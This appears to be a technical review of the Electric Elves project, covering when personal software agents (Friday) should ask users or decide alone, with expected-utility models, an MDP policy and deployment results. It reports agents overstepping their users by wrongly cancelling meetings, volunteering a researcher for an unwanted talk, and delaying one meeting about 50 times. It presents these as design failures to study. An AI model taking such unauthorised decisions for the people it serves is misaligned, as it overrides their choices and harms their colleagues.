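In the first failure, the Friday of Milind Tambe, who led the group, wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. Scerri and colleagues attribute this to over-generalisation, meaning the tree applied a pattern from its training examples to a case the pattern didn't fit. They do not give the rule, but if Tambe had cancelled three small meetings while he was away from the office, a tree trained on those examples might cancel any meeting when he was away. The trees could take account of the most senior person attending, but C4.5 has no basis for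 testing seniority until it has examples in which seniority changed the answer.

The trees also did not account for the harm of a wrong cancellation. Pynadath and colleagues had already seen one or two wrong cancellations in 2000, and suggested this omission as a possible cause. Suppose the user cancelled in six of ten similar past cases and delayed in the other four. The tree predicts a cancellation because it is the more common answer. If a wrong cancellation has a loss of 10 and a wrong delay has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for cancelling and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for delaying. By the threshold formula, Friday should cancel only if the probability that the user wants to cancel is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

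In the second failure, the time limit ran out before David Pynadath replied, so his Friday acted without him and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A short delay would have given him more time to reply, and the meeting could still have taken place. But the tree selected the action that Pynadath was most likely to choose, without accounting for how much harm each action would do if the prediction was wrong.

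In the third, a Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. Scerri and colleagues say that Friday was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but that the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else at the meeting.

Counting the colleagues' lost time would not have been enough to prevent this. Suppose each delay carries a penalty of 1 and starting without the user carries a penalty of 3. An agent that considers only the current decision will delay, because 1 is less than 3. Five minutes later it faces the same comparison and delays again, and after 50 delays the total penalty is 50. To avoid this, the agent has to consider that the user may still be missing in five minutes. It might then make one long delay, or start the meeting without the user.

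The fourth failure combined two of these faults. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. Chalupsky and colleagues explain that C4.5 had built an incorrect rule from a few examples. The second tree correctly gave Tambe the decision, and Friday asked him first, but when the five minutes passed without an answer, Friday followed the incorrect rule.

### Why neither fixed rule suits every decision

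The decision trees determined whether Friday asked the user, but a fixed rule determined what it did next. The first version waited until the user answered, while the second acted if no answer came within five minutes. Neither rule accounted for how long the user was likely to take or how much harm a wrong decision would do.

The group later estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box at their workstation, an hour to answer a message on a handheld, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If replies arrive at a constant rate, the chance of getting one within five minutes is 63% at the workstation, 8% on the handheld and about 0.2% for a talk. Friday would therefore almost always end up deciding about the presentation for Tambe, even though it asked him first. It also had no need to hurry, because bids for a talk could come in over several days.

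The stakes varied as well. The table compares the two rules for a meeting that is due to start when Friday asks its question. The average reply times are the group's estimates, and the other numbers are invented. The user's decision is worth 1, and Friday's is worth 0.9 for a routine meeting and 0.1 for an important one, where a mistake does more harm. Each minute the colleagues wait subtracts 0.01.

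| Situation | Ask and wait | Ask, then act after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| User at workstation, routine meeting | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| User at workstation, important meeting | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| User on handheld, routine meeting | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| User on handheld, important meeting | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Waiting is the better rule for a user at a workstation, especially if the meeting is important. For a routine meeting with the user on a handheld, the time limit is much better, because it saves the colleagues an average wait of an hour. (Acting without asking would be slightly better still, at 0.9.)

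Both rules do badly when the meeting is important and the user is hard to reach. One leaves the colleagues waiting, and the other makes Friday take a decision it is likely to get wrong. Changing the time limit would only reduce one of these losses by increasing the other. If Friday could move the meeting to the next day, and doing so reduced the value by 0.3, the user would almost certainly reply in time and the result would have a value of about 0.7.

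Scerri and colleagues find a similar weakness in earlier methods for handing over control, including Horvitz's. Each method commits the agent to a single choice, either to hand over the decision and wait or to act alone.

### Whether more data would have repaired the trees

Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 might eventually have learned rules that balanced the costs, handled the uncertainty and covered the special cases, but they say this would have taken a very large amount of training data.

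The reply is convincing for a personal assistant. A Friday got one example each time its user answered a question about a meeting, so it might collect a few hundred in a year. Only a few of these would involve meetings with the division director, and learning about those by trial and error means cancelling some by mistake. Because the examples came only from questions that users answered, Friday would have learned least about the times when its user was out of reach, which is when it most often had to decide alone.

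The group's own results also cast some doubt on the concession. In the test with 58 meetings, using more than 36 examples did not improve accuracy. Tambe and colleagues noticed that users' answers for meetings of middling importance sometimes seemed inconsistent. They could not tell whether the users really were inconsistent or the eleven attributes left out something the users cared about. If the attributes were incomplete, more examples with the same attributes would not have helped.

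Even if Friday could predict the user's choice perfectly, it would still need a way to decide what to do while the user is silent. Training its decision trees with a heavier penalty for wrong cancellations might have saved the meeting with the director, but it would not have determined how long Friday should wait for a reply, or whether one long delay was better than 50 short ones.

The researchers did not rule out using decision trees where reply times and the harm from delay change little from one decision to the next. A single rule may always be appropriate there, and a tree might learn it from a few examples. In the Elves, reply times changed whenever a user left their desk, and delay did much more harm for big meetings than for small ones. The researchers therefore replaced the trees with Markov decision processes, which let the agents plan ahead for the possibility that nobody answers.

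## Planning for a person who may not answer

To let Friday compare plans in advance, Scerri and colleagues built a mathematical model that assigns an expected utility to any sequence of asking, waiting, delaying a meeting and deciding alone. They call such a sequence a transfer-of-control strategy. The agent follows it step by step until somebody makes the decision, moving on to the next step if the user stays silent.

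### What the model needs to know

Decision quality is the expected utility of letting a particular party decide. It depends on how likely that party is to choose wrongly and how much harm a wrong choice does.

The model also needs a distribution of reply times, P(t), which describes how likely the user is to answer at each moment after the agent asks.

The wait cost, W(t), is what the team has lost if nobody has decided by time t. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline, such as the time when the meeting would be over.

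Finally, the agent may be able to make a coordination change, D, such as delaying the meeting. This immediately reduces the team's utility by some amount and delays the wait cost by some number of minutes.

The model has no separate term for the interruption cost. Scerri and colleagues added one only when they turned the model into a working policy.

### How to write down a strategy

Each letter in a strategy stands for a step. A means the agent decides, and e (for "entity") means it hands the decision to someone else, here the user.

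| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| e | Asks the user and waits as long as it takes |
| eA | Asks the user, then decides alone if no answer comes by a certain time |
| e(5)A | The same, with a limit of five minutes |
| eDeA | Asks, makes a coordination change if the user is silent, gives the user more time, then decides alone |

If a strategy doesn't specify times, the model assumes the best possible ones. The first version of Friday followed e whenever it asked, and the version with the time limit followed e(5)A. Some current systems also use e. For example, *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents built on language models, pauses the agent until the user responds.

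Scerri and colleagues also describe ADAH, a strategy in which the agent tries to decide first. Because it may be too busy with other computations to decide in time, it then postpones the deadline, tries again and finally asks a human (H).

### The expected utility of a strategy

Write Q_A and Q_e for the decision quality of the agent and the user, and S(T) for the probability that the user has not replied by time T. Then:

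EU(A) = Q_A(0) − W(0)

EU(e) = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [Q_e(t) − W(t)] dt

EU(eA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_e(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

The integral in the last equation covers replies that arrive before T. For each possible reply time, the integrand is the quality of the user's decision minus the wait cost up to then, weighted by how likely a reply is at that time. The final term covers the case where the user hasn't replied by T and the agent decides.

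A coordination change at time Δ, with size d and price k, changes the wait cost from then on. The total loss by a later time t becomes

W(Δ) + [W(t − d) − W(Δ − d)] + k

The team has already lost W(Δ), which the change cannot recover. The bracket is what it loses between Δ and t, at the rates that applied d minutes earlier. To get the expected utility of eDeA, one uses this total in place of W(t) for every reply or decision after Δ. (These signs follow the paper's table of equations. Its running text reverses two of them, which would make a late reply better than an early one.)

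### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten minutes before a meeting, Friday asks its user whether he will attend. A decision by the user is worth 10, and a decision by Friday is worth 6. Each minute without a decision subtracts 0.5 before the meeting is due to start, because his colleagues cannot plan, and 2 after that, because they are waiting in the room. The loss keeps growing until one of them decides. At minute ten, when the meeting is due to start, Friday can delay it by 15 minutes. The delay subtracts 1 but returns the loss to 0.5 per minute until minute 25.

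Reply times are memoryless, meaning a user who has been silent for a while is as likely to answer in the next minute as one who has just received the question. The probability that the user has not replied by time T is then e^(−T/m), where m is the mean reply time.

| Strategy | Mean reply time 5 minutes | Mean reply time 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Ask and wait without limit | 6.48 | −96.18 |
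| Ask, decide alone at minute 5 | 6.95 | 3.92 |
| Ask, decide alone at minute 10 | 7.30 | 2.01 |
| Ask, delay the meeting at minute 10, decide alone at minute 25 | 7.35 | −3.71 |

The user stays silent for ten minutes with probability e^(−2), or 0.135, so the expected decision quality is 0.865 × 10 + 0.135 × 6 = 9.46. The expected wait is 5 × 0.865 = 4.32 minutes, less than the full ten because some replies come early. At 0.5 a minute, the wait subtracts 2.16, which leaves 7.30.

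The delay adds only 0.05 because Friday rarely needs it. In 86% of cases, the user answers by minute ten and the meeting isn't delayed. If Friday instead delayed the meeting as soon as it asked, the team would be inconvenienced every time, and the strategy would be worth 6.49.

When the user's mean reply time is 60 minutes, Friday should act at once. Even a five-minute wait lowers the expected utility, because the user is unlikely to reply in that time.

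An agent that can take a decision back can benefit from asking someone who would otherwise be too slow. If the mean reply time is six minutes, asking and waiting without limit is worth 5.30, which is less than the 6 the agent gets by acting alone. Asking, then taking the decision back at minute ten if no reply has come, is worth 6.81.

The disutility of interrupting the user can be subtracted from these values. With a mean reply time of five minutes, the best strategy that involves asking gains 1.35 over acting at once, so Friday should not ask if the disutility of the interruption is greater than 1.35.

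### When to take the decision back

The best time to take a decision back depends on what one more minute of waiting would add. Suppose that both decision qualities are constant, and differentiate EU(eA) with respect to T:

dEU/dT = P(T) × [Q_e − W(T)] − P(T) × [Q_A − W(T)] − S(T) × W′(T)

The wait costs in the first two terms cancel. Writing r for the reply rate P(T)/S(T), which is the chance per minute that a user who is still silent replies, gives

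dEU/dT = S(T) × [r × (Q_e − Q_A) − W′(T)]

The agent should therefore keep waiting as long as

r × (Q_e − Q_A) > W′(T)

The left side is the chance that the user replies in the next minute times the gain from having the user decide. The right side is the loss from waiting that minute. Achloptas and Horvitz's rule for postponing an alert has the same form, but replaces the gain with the loss from interrupting a busy user.

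In the example, a mean reply time of five minutes gives a rate of 0.2, and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. This is between 0.5 and 2, so Friday should wait until the meeting is due to start and then decide. With a mean of 60 minutes, the product is 0.07, which is below 0.5, so Friday should not wait at all. Without the option of a delay, Friday should act at once if the mean is above eight minutes, and wait for as long as it takes if the mean is below two.

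The rule is based only on the next moment, so it can make the agent act too soon if the reply rate is about to rise. Suppose the user is on a call that ends in four minutes and will then take one minute on average to reply. The reply rate is zero during the call, so under the rule Friday would act now and get 6, even though waiting is worth about 7.5.

Scerri and colleagues' first lemma concerns whether a strategy should end with the agent deciding at all. It should if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected further cost of waiting for the user is greater than the gap in decision quality. (The reply probabilities in this condition have to take into account that the user has been silent so far. The printed formula does not show this adjustment.)

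The lemma doesn't determine when the agent should take over. With a mean reply time of five minutes, its condition holds from about minute two, when deciding immediately is already better than waiting indefinitely. But waiting until minute ten to decide is better than either.

If the reply rate is constant and the wait cost does not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should never stop waiting and make the decision itself. If the rate in the example had stayed at 0.5 a minute, Friday should have waited as long as necessary for a reply, with an expected utility of 7.5. Waiting another minute would always have been as worthwhile as waiting the previous one, regardless of the wait cost already incurred.

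### When buying time pays

According to the second lemma, adding a coordination change to a strategy is worthwhile if it lowers the expected wait cost by more than the cost of the change. The lemma only compares a strategy with and without the change, and both versions may be poor. With a mean reply time of 60 minutes, a plan to wait until minute 25 is worth −19.71 without a delay and −3.71 with one. Adding the delay is worthwhile, but Friday should still have acted at once.

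The table shows how much a 15-minute delay gains over the better of deciding alone and continuing to wait, if the user is still silent at minute ten. The values do not subtract the loss the delay itself causes.

| Mean reply time | Value of the delay |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.75 |
| 1 minute | 1.5 |
| 2 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 minutes | 1.4 |
| 8 minutes | 0 |

The delay is most useful when the user is too slow to wait for at the higher wait cost but likely to answer within the extra 15 minutes. If the user replies within seconds, the team waits only briefly anyway, so a lower wait cost saves little. A user who takes an hour will probably still be silent when the extra time runs out. With a delay cost of 1, the delay is worthwhile for mean reply times between 40 seconds and just under six minutes. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern with wait costs that rise exponentially.

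### Why no fixed number of delays is best

By the third lemma, any number of coordination changes is optimal for some combination of decision qualities, reply times and wait costs. A designer therefore cannot settle on a fixed number, such as one or three, for every application.

Suppose the example user, whose mean reply time is five minutes, is still silent at minute 25. Because reply times are memoryless, Friday faces the same choice as at minute ten, and a second delay is again worth about 1.43. If every delay carries a penalty of 1, Friday should keep delaying the meeting until the user replies. If the penalties for successive delays are 1, 1.2 and 1.5, it should delay twice and then decide.

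A penalty that rises with each delay is realistic for meetings, because people get more annoyed each time. Later delays can also be less useful even if the penalty stays constant. If the loss from waiting accelerates, the first delay moves the team back to a point where the loss grows more slowly, so the next delay saves less. After the deadline, delays are worthless because waiting causes no further loss.

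The length of each delay also matters. In the example, a five-minute delay is worth 0.95, so if each delay carries a penalty of 1, it produces a net loss however many times Friday repeats it. A 15-minute delay with the same penalty produces a net gain, which an agent that considered only short delays would miss.

### How often longer strategies are best

The number of possible strategies grows quickly. With 25 parties who could each make the decision, there are about six billion ways to order seven handovers. The lemmas can rule out many of them, but they don't show how often the best strategy is long.

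Scerri and colleagues tested this on randomly generated cases with between 3 and 25 parties. The quality of each party's decisions stayed constant, and its chance of replying at any moment didn't depend on how long it had already taken. The penalty for waiting grew exponentially, at a rate that varied between cases. The penalty for a coordination change and the size of the change were also random. One agent could always decide instantly, but its decisions were the lowest in quality.

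The best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. When the wait cost rose very slowly, most of the best strategies had a single step, handing the decision to the most capable party and waiting. When it rose fast, most had two steps: the agent briefly gave the most capable party a chance to decide, then took over. Strategies varied most when the wait cost rose at rates between these extremes. They often included several handovers and coordination changes, though the longest usually had fewer than eight steps.

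The 70% figure depends on how the researchers drew the random numbers, and they do not report the ranges. The experiment also included an agent that was always available as a fallback, which favoured strategies with at least two steps. It counted how often a longer strategy was best but not by how much. In the worked example, the best strategy in the table, which includes a delay, gains only 0.05 over the next best.

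Scerri and colleagues also compared the model with experiments by Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) on remotely operated robots. Those experiments varied how long the operator neglected a robot, and neglect did less harm to robots with more autonomy. When Scerri and colleagues described the four control systems as strategies, the model produced curves of a similar shape. This is fairly weak support, because they already knew the results when they chose the strategies and relative decision qualities, and they compared only the shapes of the curves.

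### If reply times are uncertain

The calculations assume that the agent knows the user's reply rate. If Friday believes the mean reply time is 5 minutes when it is 60, it will ask, delay the meeting, and get −3.71 instead of 6. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will act at once and get 6 instead of 7.35. In this example, overestimating the user's availability is much worse than underestimating it.

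Silence is often evidence that the user is out of reach, although Scerri and colleagues consider memoryless replies a reasonable approximation for users who move around. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user is at his desk, with a mean reply time of 5 minutes, and a 20% chance that he is away, with a mean of 60 minutes. As the silence continues, he is more likely to be away, and the reply rate falls. By the stopping rule, Friday should decide alone after about five and a half minutes rather than ten, which raises the expected utility from 6.24 to 6.35.

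Timing errors can also come from the computation. According to the abstract of *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains*, existing algorithms divide time into steps, which makes them slow and their handovers inaccurate. In the worked example, an agent that reconsidered only every 15 minutes could not take over at minute 10, and waiting until minute 15 would lower the expected utility from 7.30 to 6.78.

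### If decision quality changes or opinions conflict

The general equations let decision quality change over time, but Scerri and colleagues held it constant in their calculations. They concede that this may be inaccurate when new information arrives. Friday might see from the GPS device that its user is approaching the building, which would improve its own guess. The stopping rule then gains a term:

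r × (Q_e − Q_A) + Q_A′ > W′(T)

Q_A′ is how much the agent's decision improves per minute. If it improves by 0.6 a minute and delay reduces its value by 0.5 a minute, Friday should wait even if the user will never reply.

Scerri and colleagues' model also treats a decision as final, whoever makes it. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, point out that people and agents may see the world very differently and so make inconsistent decisions. For example, a user who says he will be on time may not know about the traffic jam that Friday has detected. The model would still accept his answer, and can allow for his mistake only by assigning him a lower decision quality in advance.

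Some decisions are not the agent's to make. An agent waiting for permission to delete a file permanently cannot end its strategy with A, deciding for itself. It can keep waiting, arrange for more time or give up on the deletion.

### If the agent can ask several people

Scerri and colleagues left out strategies that ask several people at once, which they considered irrelevant to the Elves. Only the user knows whether he will attend a meeting, but several people may be able to make other decisions. Suppose two colleagues could each make a decision worth 10, and each replies independently after five minutes on average. The first answer arrives after two and a half minutes on average, so asking both and taking over at minute ten is worth 8.70, compared with 7.30 for asking one. The agent has to weigh the extra 1.40 against interrupting a second person.

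Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, applied transfer-of-control strategies to a large group of drones with a few human supervisors. A small program moved around the group and either got input from a human or made the decision itself.

### If several questions compete for one person

The 2002 model plans for one decision at a time, though Scerri and colleagues acknowledged that a user given many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study this problem for several agents that share one person. In each period, the person is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. An agent that lacks a fact can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on it. It can also keep searching after it asks and withdraw the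 question if it finds the answer.

No priority score based on one task alone can always pick the right question to answer next, as an example with three tasks shows. Task A is urgent, and its missing fact has a 75% chance of being in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its missing fact has a 10% chance of being there. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, for a total expected cost of 6.100 against 6.135 for answering B first. Adding task C, whose missing fact only the person can supply, reverses the order. Answering B first now has an expected cost of 7.360, against 7.650 for answering A first. While the person answers B, the agent on task A will probably find its fact in the records, which leaves the person free to answer C.

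When there are few tasks, treating each question as if it were the only one the person had to answer does little harm on average. Wang and colleagues tested a policy that did this in 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks. Its costs were 1.24% above the minimum on average and 21% above it in the worst case. They also tested a policy that accounts for how much each question delays the others. In larger simulations, its cost reduction relative to the first policy grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

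The agents' other work also affects when they should ask. In Scerri and colleagues' model, waiting only does harm. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent with work left can lose less by waiting, because the answer may arrive while it does work it had to do anyway. In one of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search before it asks, but an agent with one more unit of work should ask at once, which means the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks fewer questions is therefore not always better designed.

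Wang and colleagues also assume known probabilities, and they tested the effect of getting these wrong. Underestimating the person's availability by 0.2 raised their policy's average excess cost from 0.10% to 0.74%, and its worst from 1.76% to 10.26%. The models are not directly comparable, but Friday's loss from waiting for a user who takes an hour to reply looks far more serious than this. Wang and colleagues' agents never act on a guess, so they cannot take a decision back from a user who doesn't reply. The 2002 model allows this but leaves out the queue of other questions.

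## The Electric Elves with a planned policy: method and results

The strategy equations find the best plan for a user whose chance of replying stays the same. But Friday's users moved around, which could quickly make them harder to reach. The MDP that Scerri and colleagues used in place of the decision trees therefore lets Friday switch strategies when its user moves.

### The delay MDP

The researchers called the version for meetings the delay MDP and used a separate copy for each meeting. A state records who has control of the decision, whether the user has replied, where the user is, the meeting's original time, how far off it is now, and its current status. Each copy has about 2,800 states, mainly because the researchers divided time very finely.

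Friday can't observe the user's arrival time in advance, so the MDP's state uses the user's location instead. A user who is away from the department just before the meeting starts will probably be late or absent.

Friday can ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by one of several lengths of time, cancel it, or announce that the user will or won't attend. Waiting can be the best choice when the meeting is far off, because users can predict their own arrival more accurately as the meeting approaches.

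If Friday asks, then in the next state the user either has replied or hasn't, with probabilities taken from the distribution of reply times. The MDP also includes probabilities that the user moves in the meantime. A delay takes effect instantly, and the MDP models it as a return to an earlier time.

The reward for each step has five parts, four of them with a weight λ that the designer sets:

Reward = value of a reply − λ₁ × disruption to the schedule − λ₂ × waiting by colleagues + λ₃ × value of the meeting − λ₄ × cost of asking

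The disruption term depends on the number of people attending, the length of the delay and the time left before the original start. It becomes infinite at the fourth delay, so Friday can delay a meeting at most three times. The waiting term depends on how late the user is likely to be. The meeting's value has two parts, one for the meeting taking place and one for the user being there. The last term is a penalty for interrupting the user, which is larger for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box on a workstation.

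Friday finds the best action in each state by value iteration, which starts with a rough value for every state and repeatedly corrects it using the values of the states that could come next.

In one resulting policy, Friday first asks the user, then waits if no reply comes. If the user still hasn't replied and the situation changes in a certain way, Friday delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. A reply at any point ends this sequence. The MDP assumes that replies are correct, meaning that a user who asks for a 15-minute delay will arrive on time for the later start.

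A second MDP decided when to close the auctions for a speaker. It had no option to delay, because moving the research meeting would have been too disruptive. The agent was more confident in its choice if most people had bid and the best bid was much higher than the next.

### Rules that users could add

After the system went into use, some users wanted to ensure that Friday left certain decisions to them. Few people could express this as a reward function, and Friday would have needed many interactions to learn it. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users set constraints that require or forbid particular states or actions.

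Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. They did this by ruling out every state in which the meeting starts at noon, so Friday could not delay an 11:45 meeting by 15 minutes. Friday may not take an action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, and if this rules out every action in an earlier state, Friday must avoid that state too.

A user can also forbid the agent from taking any action except asking. This makes sense for someone who knows they will always answer when they are in their office at the time of a meeting. If the rule applied in every situation, it would again let the agent wait indefinitely for an answer.

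When it computes a policy, Friday first obeys the prohibitions, then meets as many requirements as it can, and only then maximises expected utility. One user's constraint therefore takes priority over any loss to that user's colleagues. Scerri and colleagues prove that the resulting policy satisfies all the constraints if any policy can. Friday can detect when two constraints conflict and tell the user.

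To measure the effect on planning, the researchers combined the constraints of all their users, ten of which were distinct. These ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version they tested, and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. The paper describes this as a 50% reduction in the policy space, but it measures that space on a logarithmic scale. With 2,760 states and about 3.3 actions in each, there are roughly 10^1,400 possible policies. Halving the exponent means that the constraints removed nearly all of these policies but still left about 10^700.

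The constraints also cut computing time by 28%, and by 53% in an enlarged model with 4,400 states. No single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, so the effect for any one person would have been smaller.

### Seven months in one office

Ten people in the research group used the Elves heavily between June and December 2000. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, with fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Since the total was below 700, at most two people could have had more than 250 meetings, and they accounted for over a third of the data.

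Most users had about half their meetings delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of these delays on its own, though users often stepped in. These figures don't measure how many of the delays were justified.

The group stopped sending most of its emails about late meetings, because the Fridays passed on the news. An auction also replaced the emails that had been needed to find a speaker. The agent chose the speaker in five of seven auctions, once after only four of the nine users had bid. In another, it picked someone whose own Friday had described him as willing but not capable. A human decided the remaining two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. (The paper dates the auctions to 2001 in one table and three of them to 2000 in another. The earlier year fits the period of heavy use.)

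The auctions turned out not to need an MDP, because bids arrived in much the same pattern each time and the penalty for waiting was the same for similar meetings. The researchers replaced the general program with three lines of code for the strategy eA, which waits for bids and then decides. Using logs from three auctions, they compared when each version would have closed the bidding. The times differed by 1%, 6% and 6% of the time available. In a four-day auction, 6% is just under six hours.

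### Which strategies Friday followed

For meetings, the researchers compared the MDP's choices with the expected utilities from the strategy equations. The table gives four of their six cases. The user was an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting.

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask, wait without limit | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act | What the MDP did |
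|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Delay twice, ask, delay, act |
| Small, at meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, act |
| Large, in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | Delay twice, ask, act |
| Large, away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | Delay twice, ask, act |

Unlimited waiting produces enormous losses because the model assumes that the wait cost rises exponentially. If this cost rises faster than the chance of continued silence falls, the expected loss keeps growing until the deadline. Real colleagues would presumably leave long before the loss became so large. Unlimited waiting is the worst option under these assumptions, but the figures don't measure how bad it would be in practice.

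Scerri and colleagues report an almost exact match between the equations and the MDP, apart from delays at the start of a strategy. That is a large exception, because four of the six cases start with two delays. They explain that the MDP uses these delays to reduce its uncertainty, which can't be represented in the equations, which assume the user stays in one place. This may be right, but the equations still don't confirm a conspicuous part of Friday's behaviour. Moving a small meeting twice before asking someone who is sitting in his office also seems hard on the other attendees.

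### Whether the planned policy cured the failures

According to Scerri and colleagues, the four serious failures of the decision trees never recurred. The remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

The design explains at least part of this. A wrong cancellation now carries a large penalty, so Friday asks before it cancels. The researchers also say that Friday avoids a long run of short delays because one long delay has a higher expected utility, but this is less convincing because most of the strategies in the table contain two or three delays. The bar on a fourth delay certainly prevents a repeat of the meeting that Friday delayed almost 50 times, but a designer could have added that bar to the old system with a simple counter.

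The record is also too short to rule out rare serious errors. If Friday made one in every 350 meetings on average, it would still get through 700 meetings without any about 14% of the time. The failure in which Friday volunteered Tambe for a talk is even harder to rule out, because there were only seven auctions. If Friday made that error in one auction out of ten, it would still get through seven without any 48% of the time.

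No group of users kept the decision trees for comparison. The people judging the new policy had also designed it and knew what had gone wrong before. Some had changed their habits to suit the agents, which would itself have reduced errors. The MDP was quite likely a real improvement, since it accounts for harms that the trees ignored, but we can't tell from the deployment how much of the improvement came from planning ahead and how much from the new penalties and the limit on delays.

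### How the policy changes with the rewards

The designers had to choose the weights in the reward function by judgement. To see how much the weights mattered, they varied one weight at a time and counted the states in which the policy called for Friday to ask, delay, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend.

As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for changing the schedule, Friday asked in more states at first, then in fewer. They say that nobody had reported this effect before. A small example with invented numbers shows why it happens. Suppose the user has a 50% chance of being late, and starting on time when they are late carries a penalty of 10. The penalty for a delay does not depend on whether the user needs it. Asking carries a penalty of 1 and always gets a prompt, truthful answer.

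| Cost of a delay | Delay without asking | Start on time without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | −3.5 |
| 10 | −10 | −5 | −6 |

Friday should delay the meeting just in case when the penalty for a delay is below 2, and leave the meeting alone when it is above 8. Between those values, asking is best because either choice could be a substantial mistake.

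Raising the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting produced a similar peak in asking, but for a different reason. When the penalty is low, mistakes do little harm, so Friday can decide alone. When it is high, waiting for a user who may not reply is too risky, so Friday decides alone even though its decision may be poor. An agent that rarely asks may therefore be acting on a bad guess because it has no time to get a better one. With a high penalty, the policy also called for a third delay of the same meeting in more states.

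As the expected reply time increased, the number of states in which Friday asked stayed fairly constant, then fell quickly at a point that depended on the cost of asking. The gap in quality between Friday's decisions and the user's is often similar across states, so asking stops being worthwhile in many of them at about the same reply time. An error in the estimated reply time can therefore change much of the policy near that point, but matters little elsewhere.

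The policy was least stable when the researchers varied the value of holding the meeting without the user. The weights they used were in ranges where small changes made little difference, and they concluded that small errors in the model should not affect users much. The counts support this only in part, because a policy can change in many states while the totals stay the same, and a state that never occurs adds as much to the totals as one that occurs every day. The researchers also warn that policies for other applications may be more sensitive.

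### Privacy and office manners

The Fridays posted their users' locations on a web page. Colleagues used it to find one another, but users felt they had less privacy and worried about the security of the credit card numbers that Friday used to order lunch. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting for everyone else. The reward function includes no term for any of these effects.

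*Incident 44*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, also reports that the agents revealed a ranking of employees by value, which they used to resolve conflicts between meetings. The delay MDP requires similar numbers, because its reward depends on how much each user's presence is worth to a meeting. Such numbers may embarrass people if colleagues can see them or infer them from the program's choices.

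In *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (2008), Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues explain that they designed the project to study how software agents coordinate as a team, but ran into problems they had not anticipated with adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms. Each became a subject of research in its own right. The calculation of when to ask, which takes up most of the 2002 article, was thus a response to trouble in daily use.

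### Larger teams and shorter deadlines

If one Friday is about to delay a meeting, another doesn't need to ask its own user about it, but the delay MDP can't take this into account. Scerri and colleagues left such interactions between agents to future work because modeling them would make planning much more complex.

In their 2004 work on drones, Scerri and colleagues addressed a related problem, that no single agent in a large group sees every decision that might benefit from human advice. They represented each coordination task as an explicit role, which a program could examine to judge whether a person's input would help. This spread the work of finding good questions across the group, though they reported only initial results.

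In DEFACTO, a disaster-response simulation, a human commander and a team of software agents send fire engines to burning buildings. Human advice sometimes made the team do worse, because the commander saw the whole city but not each engine's surroundings. Schurr and colleagues concluded that agents should neither accept nor reject human input blindly.

RIAACT keeps the option of passing control back and forth but no longer treats a decision as final. If the agents judge a human decision harmful, or the human disagrees with one of theirs, the team can either carry out the decision or spend time trying to resolve the disagreement. RIAACT also plans in continuous time, so it can change its action at any moment. In one example, the human should keep control as long as more than 3.6 seconds remain. After that, the agents should take over because they decide faster, although their decisions are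 worse on average.

All the agents follow one shared plan for dealing with the human, which prevents several of them from raising the same objection at once. They coordinate everything else using ordinary teamwork rules, which saves a great deal of computation.

Schurr and colleagues tested RIAACT in DEFACTO with six fire engines and a simulated commander whose decision conflicted with the agents' view. The team had 8.7 seconds before the fires spread out of control. Over 50 runs in each setting, RIAACT saved more buildings on average than always accepting the decision or always rejecting it. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. The team nearly always resolves a disagreement in time if doing so takes 3 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 1, but succeeds only about 5% of the time if the average is 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.

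The researchers set the chance that a disagreement was worth raising at 50% and also chose the time needed to resolve it. A real commander might need longer than 8.7 seconds just to understand why the agents object, and then RIAACT would do little better than a fixed rule.

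## Rules that fix an error rate instead of weighing outcomes

The designers of the Electric Elves had to assign a weight to every outcome, from a delayed meeting to a message on a user's phone. Designers who can't do this can instead choose a tolerated error rate and have the agent ask whenever it can't stay within that rate. People may find it easier to agree that a kitchen robot can get one task in ten wrong than to agree on a numerical weight for a broken bowl.

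### The reject option

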